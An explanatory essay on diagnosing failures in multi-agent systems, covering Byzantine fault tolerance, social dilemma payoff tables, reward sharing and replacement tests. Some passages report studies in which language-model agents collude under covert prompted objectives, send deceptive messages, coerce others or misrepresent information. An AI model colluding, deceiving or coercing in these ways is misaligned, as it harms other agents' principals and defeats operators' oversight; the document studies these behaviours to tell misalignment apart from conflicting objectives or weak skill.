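Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, consider a group in which each agent has a *cost function*, which gives that agent's cost for every possible joint decision. In their simplest example, the agents are robots, the decision is a meeting place, and each robot's cost is the cost of getting there. A trustworthy server collects the cost functions and looks for the decision with the lowest total cost.

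Up to t of the n agents may be *Byzantine*, the computer science term for components that can behave in any way. They may send false cost functions and coordinate their reports. The goal is for the server to find a decision that is best for the honest agents alone, without being told which agents are honest. A method is *t-resilient* if it always finds such a decision despite up to t Byzantine agents.

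Gupta and Vaidya prove that a t-resilient method exists if and only if the objectives overlap heavily enough to satisfy a condition called *2t-redundancy*. This condition requires that any n − 2t honest agents have exactly the same best decisions as all the honest agents together. The theorem assumes that fewer than half the agents are faulty and that the costs are smooth and bowl-shaped (differentiable and convex).

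With three agents and one possible fault, n − 2t is 1, so each honest agent alone must have the same best decisions as the group. To see why, let each corridor robot's cost be its squared distance from its target. The best meeting place is then the average of the honest robots' targets. The server receives the targets 0, 0 and 6.

| Which report is false | Honest targets | Best meeting place |
|---|---|---|
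| None | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |
| Robot 3's | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1's | 0, 6 | 3 |
| Robot 2's | 0, 6 | 3 |

The server receives the same three reports in every row, so it must give the same answer each time, and no single answer is right for all the rows. If the honest robots were known to share one target, the problem would disappear. At least two of the three robots are honest, so two reports would match, and any matching pair would include an honest robot.

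### How the proof works

The general proof also compares situations, which Gupta and Vaidya call executions, that the server cannot tell apart. It assumes that a t-resilient method exists and derives the properties the objectives must then have.

Suppose every agent is honest and the method returns the decision x. If agent i is instead faulty but reports the same cost function, the server receives the same reports and must again return x. So x minimises the total cost both with and without agent i's reported cost. The slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth curve, so both totals have zero slope at x. Their difference, agent i's reported cost, must then have zero slope there too. Because that cost is bowl-shaped, x is its minimum. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so a single decision must be best for all of them.

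The rest of the proof shows why sharing one best decision is not enough. Suppose that n − 2t honest agents would all be content with a decision y, another honest agent would not, and the t faulty agents send cost functions whose only minimum is y. The server should reject y, since another decision would suit every honest agent. But the same reports could arise if the t agents that sent those functions were honest and t of the others were faulty, in which case y would be the only correct answer. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, so the method must fail in one of them.

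This means even compatible objectives can fail the condition. Suppose any meeting point from 0 to 2 metres satisfies robot 1's objective and any from 1 to 3 metres satisfies robot 2's, so any point from 1 to 2 metres satisfies both. Robot 3 then reports that only 0.5 metres satisfies its own. The right meeting point is between 1 and 2 metres if robot 3's report is false, but 0.5 metres if robot 2's is false, since that point satisfies robots 1 and 3.

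With more agents, redundancy no longer requires identical objectives. For example, four robots might be looking for a landmark, each knowing only that the landmark lies on a certain line, with all four lines running in different directions. Any two correct lines cross at the landmark, so the redundancy condition holds for one fault. The server can look for a point where three lines meet, because at least two of those lines are correct and they cross only at the landmark.

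Gupta and Vaidya compare the condition with error-correcting codes, which can correct t wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2t + 1 places. Sending every digit three times lets the receiver correct one error. If every digit is sent only twice, the receiver can detect an error but can't tell which copy is wrong. Similarly, a disagreement between two robots doesn't show which one is wrong if nobody has checked their assignments.

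### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about guaranteeing the best decision, not identifying the faulty agent. A faulty robot that happens to report the shared target does no harm, and the server finds the right meeting place without detecting the fault. An operator with the work orders may be able to identify a disobedient robot even when the server cannot guarantee the best meeting place.

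The theorem is also a worst-case result, because its proof relies on false reports that perfectly imitate honest ones. A robot with a loose cable is unlikely to produce such a report, so a method without any guarantee may still handle ordinary breakdowns well. The theorem doesn't distinguish misalignment from capability failure either, since an agent is Byzantine whenever its behaviour doesn't match its true cost function, whatever the reason.

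More detailed reports would not be enough. In the proof, the server already receives a complete cost function from every agent, but it does not know which reports to believe.

For cases without redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee that applies when costs are never negative. Their method calculates the lowest total cost for every group of n − t agents and adopts the decision of the group whose total is lowest. In the corridor, robots 1 and 2 can meet at 0 with a total cost of 0, while either of them paired with robot 3 has a total cost of at least 18, so the method chooses 0. If robot 3's assignment was the charger, robot 3 is honest and has a cost of 36 at 0. The method protects most of the honest agents, but it treats an honest agent that disagrees with them the same way as a faulty one.

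Exact redundancy is hard for machines with noisy sensors to meet. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) relax it by allowing the best decisions of the smaller and larger groups to be up to a distance ε apart. They prove that no method can guarantee an answer within ε of the honest agents' best decision unless this relaxed condition holds. If it holds, some method can guarantee an answer within 2ε.

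For three robots with squared-distance costs and one possible fault, ε is half the largest gap between two targets. If the targets are 0, 0.2 and 0.4 metres, ε is 0.2 metres. No method can guarantee an error below 0.2 metres, but some method can guarantee an error of at most 0.4 metres, which may be good enough. If two honest robots have targets of 0 and 6 metres, ε is 3 metres. A false report of −6 does the most damage, because the server cannot tell whether the honest targets are 0 and 6, with a best point of 3, or 0 and −6, with a best point of −3. Any answer will be wrong by at least 3 metres in one of those cases. A faulty agent can therefore mislead the group more when the honest objectives are further apart.

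How often redundancy occurs depends on the application. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) says that it arises naturally when several sensors observe the same object, or when machines learn from the same kind of data. But Liu and colleagues point out that the machines' data usually differ in practice.

Gupta and colleagues propose a method that needs no server. Each agent receives the others' estimates, discards the f estimates furthest from its own (where f is the maximum number of faulty agents), and moves towards the rest while staying among its own best decisions. Their guarantee requires at least seven agents when one may be faulty. Suppose an engineer used the method with seven robots, six assigned to the marker and one to the charger. The six would discard the seventh robot's estimate every time, just as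 they would if it were broken. Such filters work well when the engineer knows that the objectives agree, but a discarded estimate is poor evidence of a fault when the objectives may conflict.

### A coercive agent with normal returns

In the corridor, the metrics at least showed that the robots had failed to gather. But a group can also score well while one member forces the others to give way. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* describes such a case in a small foraging simulation of agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). One agent, called the "Tyrant", could penalise the others unilaterally. The group settled into behaviour that earned high rewards, and standard metrics barely distinguished it from a group whose members had equal powers. A *coercion index*, which tracks how the other agents yield to credible threats, revealed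 the difference.

The paper draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished agreement that people reach through reasons from success that one party achieves by influencing the others. Reward totals do not separate the two, because a threat that works need never be carried out and so may not lower the group's total. Suppose two foragers share two patches that yield eight berries each. If one forager scares the other away from the nearer patch, the total is still 16 and each still gets eight, so a measure of equality would also give a perfect score.

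Coercion is sometimes easier to notice. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that shared a resource they could exhaust. Some groups included a dominant agent. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate fell by 34.5% and efficiency by 19.9% under a "boss". They fell by 72.7% and 51.7% under a more powerful "king", and by 87.3% and 61.4% under a king that could also misrepresent information. The dominant agents were taking so much that the resource ran out. Outcome metrics therefore detect coercion when it worsens the outcomes they measure, but can miss it when the dominant agent gets its way without worsening them.

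The coercion index improves on total reward, although the evidence for it comes from one deliberately minimal environment. But it does not show whether a coercive agent is pursuing its assigned objective. If the designers rewarded each forager for its own food, the Tyrant may be pursuing its assigned objective faithfully, and the coercion results from separate interests and unequal powers. If they had told it to forage without threatening anyone, the same index value would be evidence of misalignment.

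### Would richer metrics or more data be enough?

The coercion index might make better metrics seem like the solution, and they do find things that totals miss. *Colosseum* (2026) tests for collusion among language-model agents, including a team that runs a simulated hospital. The experimenters gave some agents a different objective in their prompts, such as raising their own coalition's joint reward without changing the overall reward. When a coalition with this covert objective included the agent that hands out resources, overall *regret* (how far a result falls short of the best possible) was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as in a team without colluders. Measuring the coalition separately usually showed that it had gained an advantage.

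An experimenter who chose the coalition can easily make that measurement. An outsider looking at ten agents would have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible trios to check, and some would come out ahead by chance. The coalition's advantage is also the same whether the colluders followed their assignments or departed from them. They followed them if the added instructions came from someone with the authority to set the agents' objectives, and departed from them if an intruder added the instructions.

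Metrics of suspicious behaviour have a similar weakness. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues counted deceptive messages sent by agents based on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation. Deception was most common among agents whose goals agreed, at 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% among competitors and 19.31% in groups with mixed goals. Treating frequent deception as a sign of conflicting objectives would therefore have given the wrong answer in this simulation.

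Some metrics also don't measure what they are supposed to. *On the pitfalls of measuring emergent communication* describes agents that learned simple games with a message channel. Their messages had no effect on any other agent, but a common measure still counted them as communication because they predicted what the sender would do next. An experimenter could discover this by altering a message and checking whether the recipient behaved differently.

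*AgentCollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language-model agents, uses this kind of intervention. It plants material in a team's exchanges to measure failures such as the spread of a false belief or the leaking of private context. It also disturbs the teams by increasing amounts to check that the metrics respond. A metric validated this way is much better evidence of *how* a team fails, but it still doesn't establish what the agents were assigned to do.

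Collecting more data of the same kind does not help identify the cause when every candidate cause predicts the same data. Suppose that, before the corridor run, the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that robot 3 is misaligned, a 50% chance that the assignments conflict and a 30% chance that the camera is faulty. All three causes predict exactly the run that the operator then sees, so these probabilities do not change, and they would not change after a thousand identical runs.

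The written assignments do change the probabilities. If the work order shows that the operator assigned the marker to robot 3, that rules out conflicting objectives. The remaining probabilities, 20% for misalignment and 30% for a faulty camera, total only 50%, so they double to 40% and 60%.

An intervention can distinguish the remaining two causes. Suppose the operator moves the marker from 0 to 2 metres and runs the robots again, so that robots 1 and 2 head for 2. If robot 3 is pursuing the charger, its target is still 6, and the robots come to rest at 2.67, 2.67 and 4.67, with a dispersion of 0.94. If its camera places the marker six metres too far along, its target moves to 8, and they come to rest at 3, 3 and 6, with a dispersion of 1.41. Dispersion differs here, unlike in the original run, because moving the marker changes robot 3's target only if the camera is at fault.

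The right intervention depends on the suspected causes. Moving the marker would not distinguish a misaligned robot from one assigned to the charger, because both would still head for 6. It also would not expose a misaligned robot whose objective was to stay six metres past the marker, because that robot would behave exactly like the one with the faulty camera. Another intervention is to replace robot 3 with a robot known to pursue the same assignment faithfully.

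Testing each agent on its own is of limited help. If the assignments conflict, every robot in the corridor will still pass, because each goes where it should when no other robot is there. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) makes the same point about language-model agents that share a resource. Each can follow its own objective while their repeated actions together cause harm, and testing the agents separately will not always reveal that harm.

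*Worse Together* (2026) reports that, in four environments, separate agents that each served a different user often performed worse than a single coordinator. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work, and requests that never reached or influenced the other agent. The paper also notes that agents with incompatible goals can escalate into a turf war. An operator who knew only the size of the shortfall could not tell which of these causes was responsible.

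Redundancy is useful when the operator doesn't have the exact assignments. Suppose the work orders for the corridor are lost, but the operator is sure that all three robots had the same target and that at most one is faulty. If robots 1 and 2 are heading for the same place and robot 3 is heading elsewhere, the operator can conclude that robot 3 is at fault without knowing the target. This conclusion depends on both assumptions. If the robots could have had different targets, robot 3 may have been following its orders. If two robots could be faulty, for instance because both received the same bad software update, robot 3 may be the only one that works.

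## Testing whether the assigned objectives conflict

In the corridor, the conflict was clear from the assignments alone, but sometimes it also depends on the environment. If an operator tells two robots in one orchard to pick as many apples as they can, whether they work peacefully side by side or fight depends on how fast the apples grow and what the robots can do to each other. An investigator can test this by simulating the orchard, giving agents the same assignments, and measuring how many apples they pick when they behave in different ways.

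*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out a procedure that researchers still use to test whether agents' objectives conflict. It looks for *social dilemmas*, games in which all the agents do better if they all cooperate, but individual reward can give each of them a reason not to. In a *sequential* social dilemma, the agents play over many steps, so cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single choice.

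### Greed and fear

In these games an agent *cooperates* if it acts for the common benefit and *defects* if it acts for itself at the others' expense. With two interchangeable agents there are four possible payoffs:

- R (reward) is what each agent gets if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect.
- S (sucker) is what an agent gets for cooperating with a defector.
- T (temptation) is what an agent gets for defecting against a cooperator.

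The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S also holds. The third condition means that players get more from steady cooperation than from taking turns exploiting each other.

*Greed* is T − R, the amount an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. *Fear* is P − S, the amount it saves by defecting against a defector. The three classic dilemmas differ in which of these is positive. The payoffs below are examples from Leibo and colleagues.

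| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns a higher reward by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. In Chicken, defecting is better only if the other agent cooperates, and in Stag Hunt, only if the other agent defects.

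Greed is the more useful of the two for diagnosis. When T is greater than R, each agent gets its highest payoff by exploiting the other, so they cannot both get it. In Stag Hunt, both agents get their highest payoff when they cooperate, so their objectives are compatible at that outcome. They may still fail to cooperate because neither trusts the other, but that is closer to a capability failure of the group than to a conflict between their assigned objectives.

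### Filling in the payoff table

A simulated robot has no button marked "cooperate". It moves, turns and acts a thousand times in an episode, so Leibo and colleagues apply the two labels to whole policies. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a number that measures the relevant social behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks others.
2. Train agents under different conditions, such as plentiful and scarce resources, so that they learn different behaviour.
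3. Set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating and policies above the upper one as defecting. Those in between get no label.
4. Play the labelled policies against one another in every pairing, and average the rewards over many episodes.
5. Enter the averages in a table as R, P, S and T, and check the inequalities.

The result is an *empirical payoff matrix*. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) describes the general idea. The players are the same as in the underlying game, but each chooses between styles of play instead of single actions, and the payoffs come from simulation.

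For example, suppose two peaceful robots pick 30 apples each per episode and two aggressive ones pick 18 each. When an aggressive robot meets a peaceful one, it picks 40 and the peaceful one picks 8. Then R is 30, P is 18, S is 8 and T is 40. All the inequalities hold, and greed and fear are both 10, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the apples instead grow so fast that fighting only wastes time, the same policies might give an R of 50, a P of 44, an S of 47 and a T of 48. Greed is then −2 and fear is −3, so there is no dilemma, although the robots' assignments have not changed.

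### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the procedure on two games. In the first, *Gathering*, two players collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and a collected apple reappears after a delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. The shooter gets no reward for this, but can collect apples alone until the other player returns. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear, which controls scarcity, and how long a removed player stayed out. They measured how often a player fired while both were in play.

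After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

To fill in the payoff tables, the researchers labelled policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then played the policies against each other at each combination of scarcity and removal time. Some combinations were not dilemmas, but most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples, and the fear came from the danger of being removed. Two aggressive players usually take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

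In the second game, *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers varied the radius and the size of the group bonus, and measured the average number of wolves at each capture. Increasing either the radius or the bonus led to more joint captures. To cooperate, the wolves either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Across these settings, the payoff tables included all three classic dilemmas.

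Both players in Gathering were assigned the same objective, to maximise their own apples, and were trained on that reward alone. Where the table shows greed and fear, the assigned reward favours shooting, so the aggression comes from the game, even though someone who watched one player repeatedly shoot the other might suspect that it had picked up a harmful objective of its own. Retraining the aggressive player on the same reward would probably bring the shooting back, whereas making apples grow faster or removing players for less time would reduce it.

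The payoff table can also give the investigator reason to look for a fault in the player. If a player keeps shooting where apples are so plentiful that shooting earns it nothing, the game does not explain its behaviour. A payoff table shows only that faithful agents would have a motive to defect, not that a particular agent acted on that motive.

### Why the amount of defection can mislead

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rewards the same but gave the players larger neural networks. This increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack. They attribute this to larger networks making difficult behaviour easier to learn. The difficult behaviour is defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

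If an operator upgrades the robots and then sees more attacks, the cause could be greater skill rather than a change in anyone's objective. A low attack rate is just as ambiguous, because the agents may have a motive to attack but aim too poorly to succeed. Skill also affects the payoff table, because a policy that cannot aim gains little from attacking. A table built from weak policies may therefore understate greed.

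The researchers changed two other properties of the learners. Storing more past experience for training reduced defection in both games, probably because players got better at dodging the beam and wolves got better at hunting together. Giving more weight to future rewards increased defection in both. This makes sense in Gathering, where the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

In the theory of repeated games, patience can have the opposite effect. The *discount factor* γ is the present value of one unit of reward in the next round. Suppose two agents repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above, and each will defect for ever if the other defects once. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), a payoff of 4 followed by endless payoffs of 1. Cooperation is worth more when γ is 0.5 (6 against 5), defection is worth more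 when γ is 0.2 (4.25 against 3.75), and the two are equal when γ is 1/3.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes from such results that whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on a discount factor someone set in a configuration file, and that which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their learning algorithm. For patient agents, the possible equilibria include equal cooperation and very lopsided outcomes. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack treated each other as part of the environment, so they were poorly equipped to make or respond to threats, which may be why patience did not help them.

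Even multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can change what agents learn. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that let agents reward or penalise one another. One established method produced a high rate of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a much lower rate when the researchers rescaled the payoffs, although greed and fear were both still present. The rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence of conflict. The inequalities are better evidence because they compare what each style of play earns rather than how often agents adopt it.

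### Groups of more than two

A payoff table grows quickly with the number of agents. With two styles of play, two agents have four combinations, but seven agents have 128. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so seven agents need just eight cases, from zero cooperators to seven. Researchers usually plot the payoffs in a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. One line shows what an agent earns by cooperating and another shows what it earns by defecting, both plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate. The diagram shows greed if defecting earns more when many others cooperate, and fear if defecting earns more when few do.

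*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) drew these diagrams for nine environments. It used agents trained on a shared group reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors, rather than setting thresholds. *Clean Up*, in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, showed greed. Apples needed at least three cooperators to clean the river, and once there were enough, an agent did better by leaving the cleaning to them. Three versions of *Commons Harvest*, an orchard game like the one Perolat and colleagues used, showed fear. In the open version, a single defector severely cut everyone else's returns by permanently stripping patch after patch of apples.

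A cooperative agent may start to defect when its teammates do. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed this in current language models in *OpenSocialJax*. Teams of five agents played versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules, such as which tools removed which waste, and each agent tried to maximise its own reward. In Commons Harvest, a team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 held back enough to keep the apples growing much longer than any other team did, though its apples eventually ran out too. The researchers then put one copy in a team with four other models, which stripped the patches. The copy soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

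The model and its assignment were the same in both teams. An operator who saw only the mixed team could not have known that this agent behaved differently with better partners. In the river game, the same model kept cleaning even when two of its partners had almost stopped, and its return fell far below what it earned among copies of itself. The evidence comes from only three sampled environments per game, so the details may not replicate, but the contrast in the orchard game is what we would expect from fear.

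The study also shows that the choice of behaviour measure matters, because a fall in the number of agents cleaning can reflect either division of labour or free-riding. Guo and colleagues calculated the *effective number of cleaners*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each agent's share of the work. If five agents clean equally, it is 5. If one does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5. This number fell over repeated trials for nearly every model. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns stayed high, so the agents were dividing the labour sensibly. But for GPT-6-Sol and three other models, total cleaning and returns both fell, which points to free-riding.

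### How strong is the conflict?

The inequalities show whether there is a dilemma, but a designer also needs to know how much would have to change to resolve it. Sourbut and colleagues answer a related question with a distance between payoff functions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, propose a measure that doubles as a remedy. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that

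reward after sharing = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

The *self-interest level* is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. The lower the level, the more they must share and the stronger the conflict between their objectives.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the level is 3/4. Each agent keeps a share s of its payoff and passes the rest to its partner. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives 3 for any s, because both agents earn 3. Defecting gives 4s, because the partner earns 0 and has nothing to pass on. Cooperating is therefore better if 3 > 4s, which means s < 3/4. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 4(1 − s), the part of its 4 that the partner passes on, while defecting gives 1. Cooperating is again better if s < 3/4.

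| Share kept | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 1 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. An agent that keeps three quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of its partner's therefore gains 0.75 and loses 0.75 by defecting, so it breaks even. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, the break-even share is 2/3.

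Willis and colleagues define a dilemma slightly differently from Leibo and colleagues, requiring that each agent's switch to cooperation raise the group's total reward, whatever the others do. This guarantees that enough reward sharing will always resolve the dilemma. With n agents, an agent that keeps 1/n of its reward ends up with the group's average, so it does best by raising the total. The level can therefore never fall below 1/n, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.14 for seven.

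Levels are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to three agents by letting each cooperator split its gift of 3 between the other two. A defector still gains 1 and the others lose 3 in total, but each of them now passes the defector only half of what it gives up, so the level drops from 3/4 to 3/5.

### Estimating the level by training

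Nobody can calculate the self-interest level by hand for a game of thousands of steps. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training agents with less and less self-interest until they cooperate.

One test starts with a single agent and adds others one at a time, each rewarded only for its own earnings. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents sustained the orchard, but it collapsed with five to seven. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole apple, while everyone shares the loss of future growth, so the incentive to over-pick rises with group size.

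The researchers then reduce the share s in stages and continue the training at each stage. Starting from agents that have already learned to be selfish makes the test harder. If even these agents switch, cooperation is probably the only behaviour that lasts at that level of sharing. The researchers do five independent training runs, each with a different random seed and 18 million steps per stage. They find the share with the highest average total reward, then use Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to see which other shares gave significantly lower rewards. The estimate is the largest share whose reward was not significantly lower, with a p-value of 0.1 as the cutoff. The table gives the average total reward for seven agents, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

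| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, each agent gives away 71% of what it earns, or about 12% to each of the other six agents. By this measure, both games contain a strong conflict.

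The result for Commons Harvest looks fairly solid. As the share falls from 0.33 to 0.29, the average almost doubles and the spread shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size, because all five groups now recover. The estimate for Clean Up depends more on the choice of significance cutoff. At a share of 0.29 the p-value was 0.06, so the more common cutoff of 0.05 would have given an estimate of 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The evidence therefore does not establish that the conflict is stronger in Clean Up.

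The estimated level is also conservative. When the researchers trained agents that had never learned to be selfish in a group, the agents cooperated at a share slightly above it, though they took longer to do so.

Reward sharing can also help separate conflict from lack of skill. Even after sharing restored the orchard, seven agents together earned less than a single agent had earned alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating. At a share of 0.14, all seven agents are in effect working for the same total reward, so a conflict of interest can't explain the shortfall.

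### Training failures that look like conflict

In the third environment, *Externality Mushrooms*, the agents' objectives seemed to conflict. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five, and a blue one gives 3 split among the other four. An agent looking for a quick reward will eat red, since a green mushroom gives it only 0.4.

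Yet sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. In the Schelling diagram, the total was highest when one agent defected, which rules out a dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it. This is because even a completely selfish agent does better by eating green. It gets less now, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent later gains from all the green mushrooms that the others eat.

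Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. They never discovered the benefit of eating green ones, which came many steps later and through the actions of others. This was a capability failure, and introducing the agents one at a time largely fixed it, but to someone measuring only behaviour and total reward, it would have looked exactly like a conflict of interest.

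In the *SocialJax* version of the game, sharing did raise the total return, from 232 when agents kept all their rewards to 415 when each valued a co-player's reward half as much as its own. The different layout may fully explain this. But the agents also trained without the gradual introduction, so sharing may have made up for something they had failed to learn. An incentive that improves results, such as sharing here or the payments that got o3 to send information, does not prove that the assigned objectives conflicted.

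The opposite error is also possible, because sharing rewards creates its own difficulties. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a whole team receives one reward, an agent cannot tell whether its own action or another agent's produced it. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, agents with a fully shared reward achieved a return of 970, while agents that valued a co-player's reward half as much as their own achieved 1,780. Someone who tested only the fully shared reward would have underestimated what resolving the conflict could achieve. Willis and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing each level of sharing with the best-performing one.

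Investigators can check for a training failure by changing how the agents learn while keeping the rewards the same. If introducing the task gradually, training for longer or using a larger network removes the problem, it was a training failure. If the problem persists after all of these changes, conflicting objectives become a more likely cause, although an untried training method might still work.

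### Choices that affect the answer

Every version of the test depends on which behaviour the analyst counts as cooperation. *SocialJax* measures cooperation in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left on the trees. This works for agents that try to eat apples, but some agents trained to be altruistic ate none and left them for others. These agents scored very well on the measure while the group's return fell. It helps to repeat the analysis with different thresholds or measures, and to distrust a dilemma that appears with only one of them.

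The result also depends on which policies are compared. The *SocialJax* diagrams for Commons Harvest showed fear but no greed, meaning that an agent gained nothing by defecting when all the others cooperated. Willis and colleagues found that an agent gained by defecting however many of the others cooperated. The two studies used different environments, but their defecting policies also differed. An agent that strips every patch harms itself along with everyone else, while one that takes slightly more than its share may benefit. A payoff table covers only the policies the analyst chose, so an absence of greed is weak evidence that no form of defection would benefit an agent.

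The result can also depend on the cutoff for an acceptable return. *SocialJax* looks for the least reward sharing that achieves 95% of the best return. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the best return was 420, with a fully shared reward, so the cutoff was 399. Agents that valued a co-player's reward three quarters as much as their own averaged 393, with a standard deviation of 21. Because that average was six points below the cutoff, *SocialJax* classified the environment as needing a fully shared reward.

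Averages over agents can mislead when the agents differ. Leibo and colleagues give both players the same R, P, S and T, and Schelling diagrams average over all cooperators and all defectors. That is reasonable for identical agents with random starting positions. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) instead writes the conditions separately for each agent. Suppose that a strong forager and a weak one have these payoffs:

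| | Strong forager | Weak forager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T | 7 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| P | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The strong forager gets 5 from fighting and only 4 from peace, so it has no reason to accept a truce without compensation. The averaged payoffs understate this conflict because they form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both foragers would gain from a truce.

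Equal sharing can also make agents give up more of their rewards than necessary when they affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues (2023) describe a ring of three agents in which each one's cooperation benefits only the next. The agents can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards if everyone shares equally, but 3/4 if each shares only with the agent whose cooperation it depends on.

Objectives can conflict without creating a social dilemma, so a negative result doesn't show that the assigned objectives are compatible. The two self-driving cars that both want the motorway have conflicting objectives, but they fail the inequalities whichever road counts as cooperating. If cooperating means taking the beachfront, R is 0 and P is 3, so mutual cooperation is worse than mutual defection. If it means taking the motorway, R is 3 and S is 6, so a cooperating agent does better when its partner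 defects. The inequalities detect situations in which all the agents would gain by cooperating in the same way, but miss those in which the agents need to take different roles or one agent's gain is another's loss.

All of these methods also require the investigator to run the environment many times, change the number of agents or the supply of resources, and usually train new agents from scratch. For warehouse robots, that means using a simulator that reproduces the real scarcity. Gathering was a dilemma at some rates of apple growth and not at others, so a simulated warehouse with one more charger than the real one could show no conflict among robots that compete for chargers every day.

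## Testing whether one agent departs from its objective

An investigator can use the *replacement test* to find out whether a particular agent pursues its assigned objective faithfully, which a payoff table cannot show. The investigator reruns the system with a *reference agent* in the suspect's place. This agent has the same assigned objective and is already known to pursue it faithfully. If the failure disappears, the original agent fell short of its assignment; otherwise, the assigned objectives themselves may be the cause.

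### Replacing robot 3

In the corridor, robots 1 and 2 stop at 1 metre and robot 3 stops at 4 metres, giving a dispersion of 1.41. Suppose the operator has a spare robot and has checked that it drives to whatever target is in its work order when alone in the corridor. The operator gives it robot 3's work order and starts it where robot 3 started.

If the order names the marker, all three robots now head for 0 metres. Each moves to half the group's mean position, so they are together at 2 metres after one step and stay together on the way to the marker. Dispersion is 0, so the failure was due to robot 3. If the order names the charger, the spare robot does what robot 3 did and dispersion is 1.41 again, so robot 3 obeyed its order and the failure was due to the assignments.

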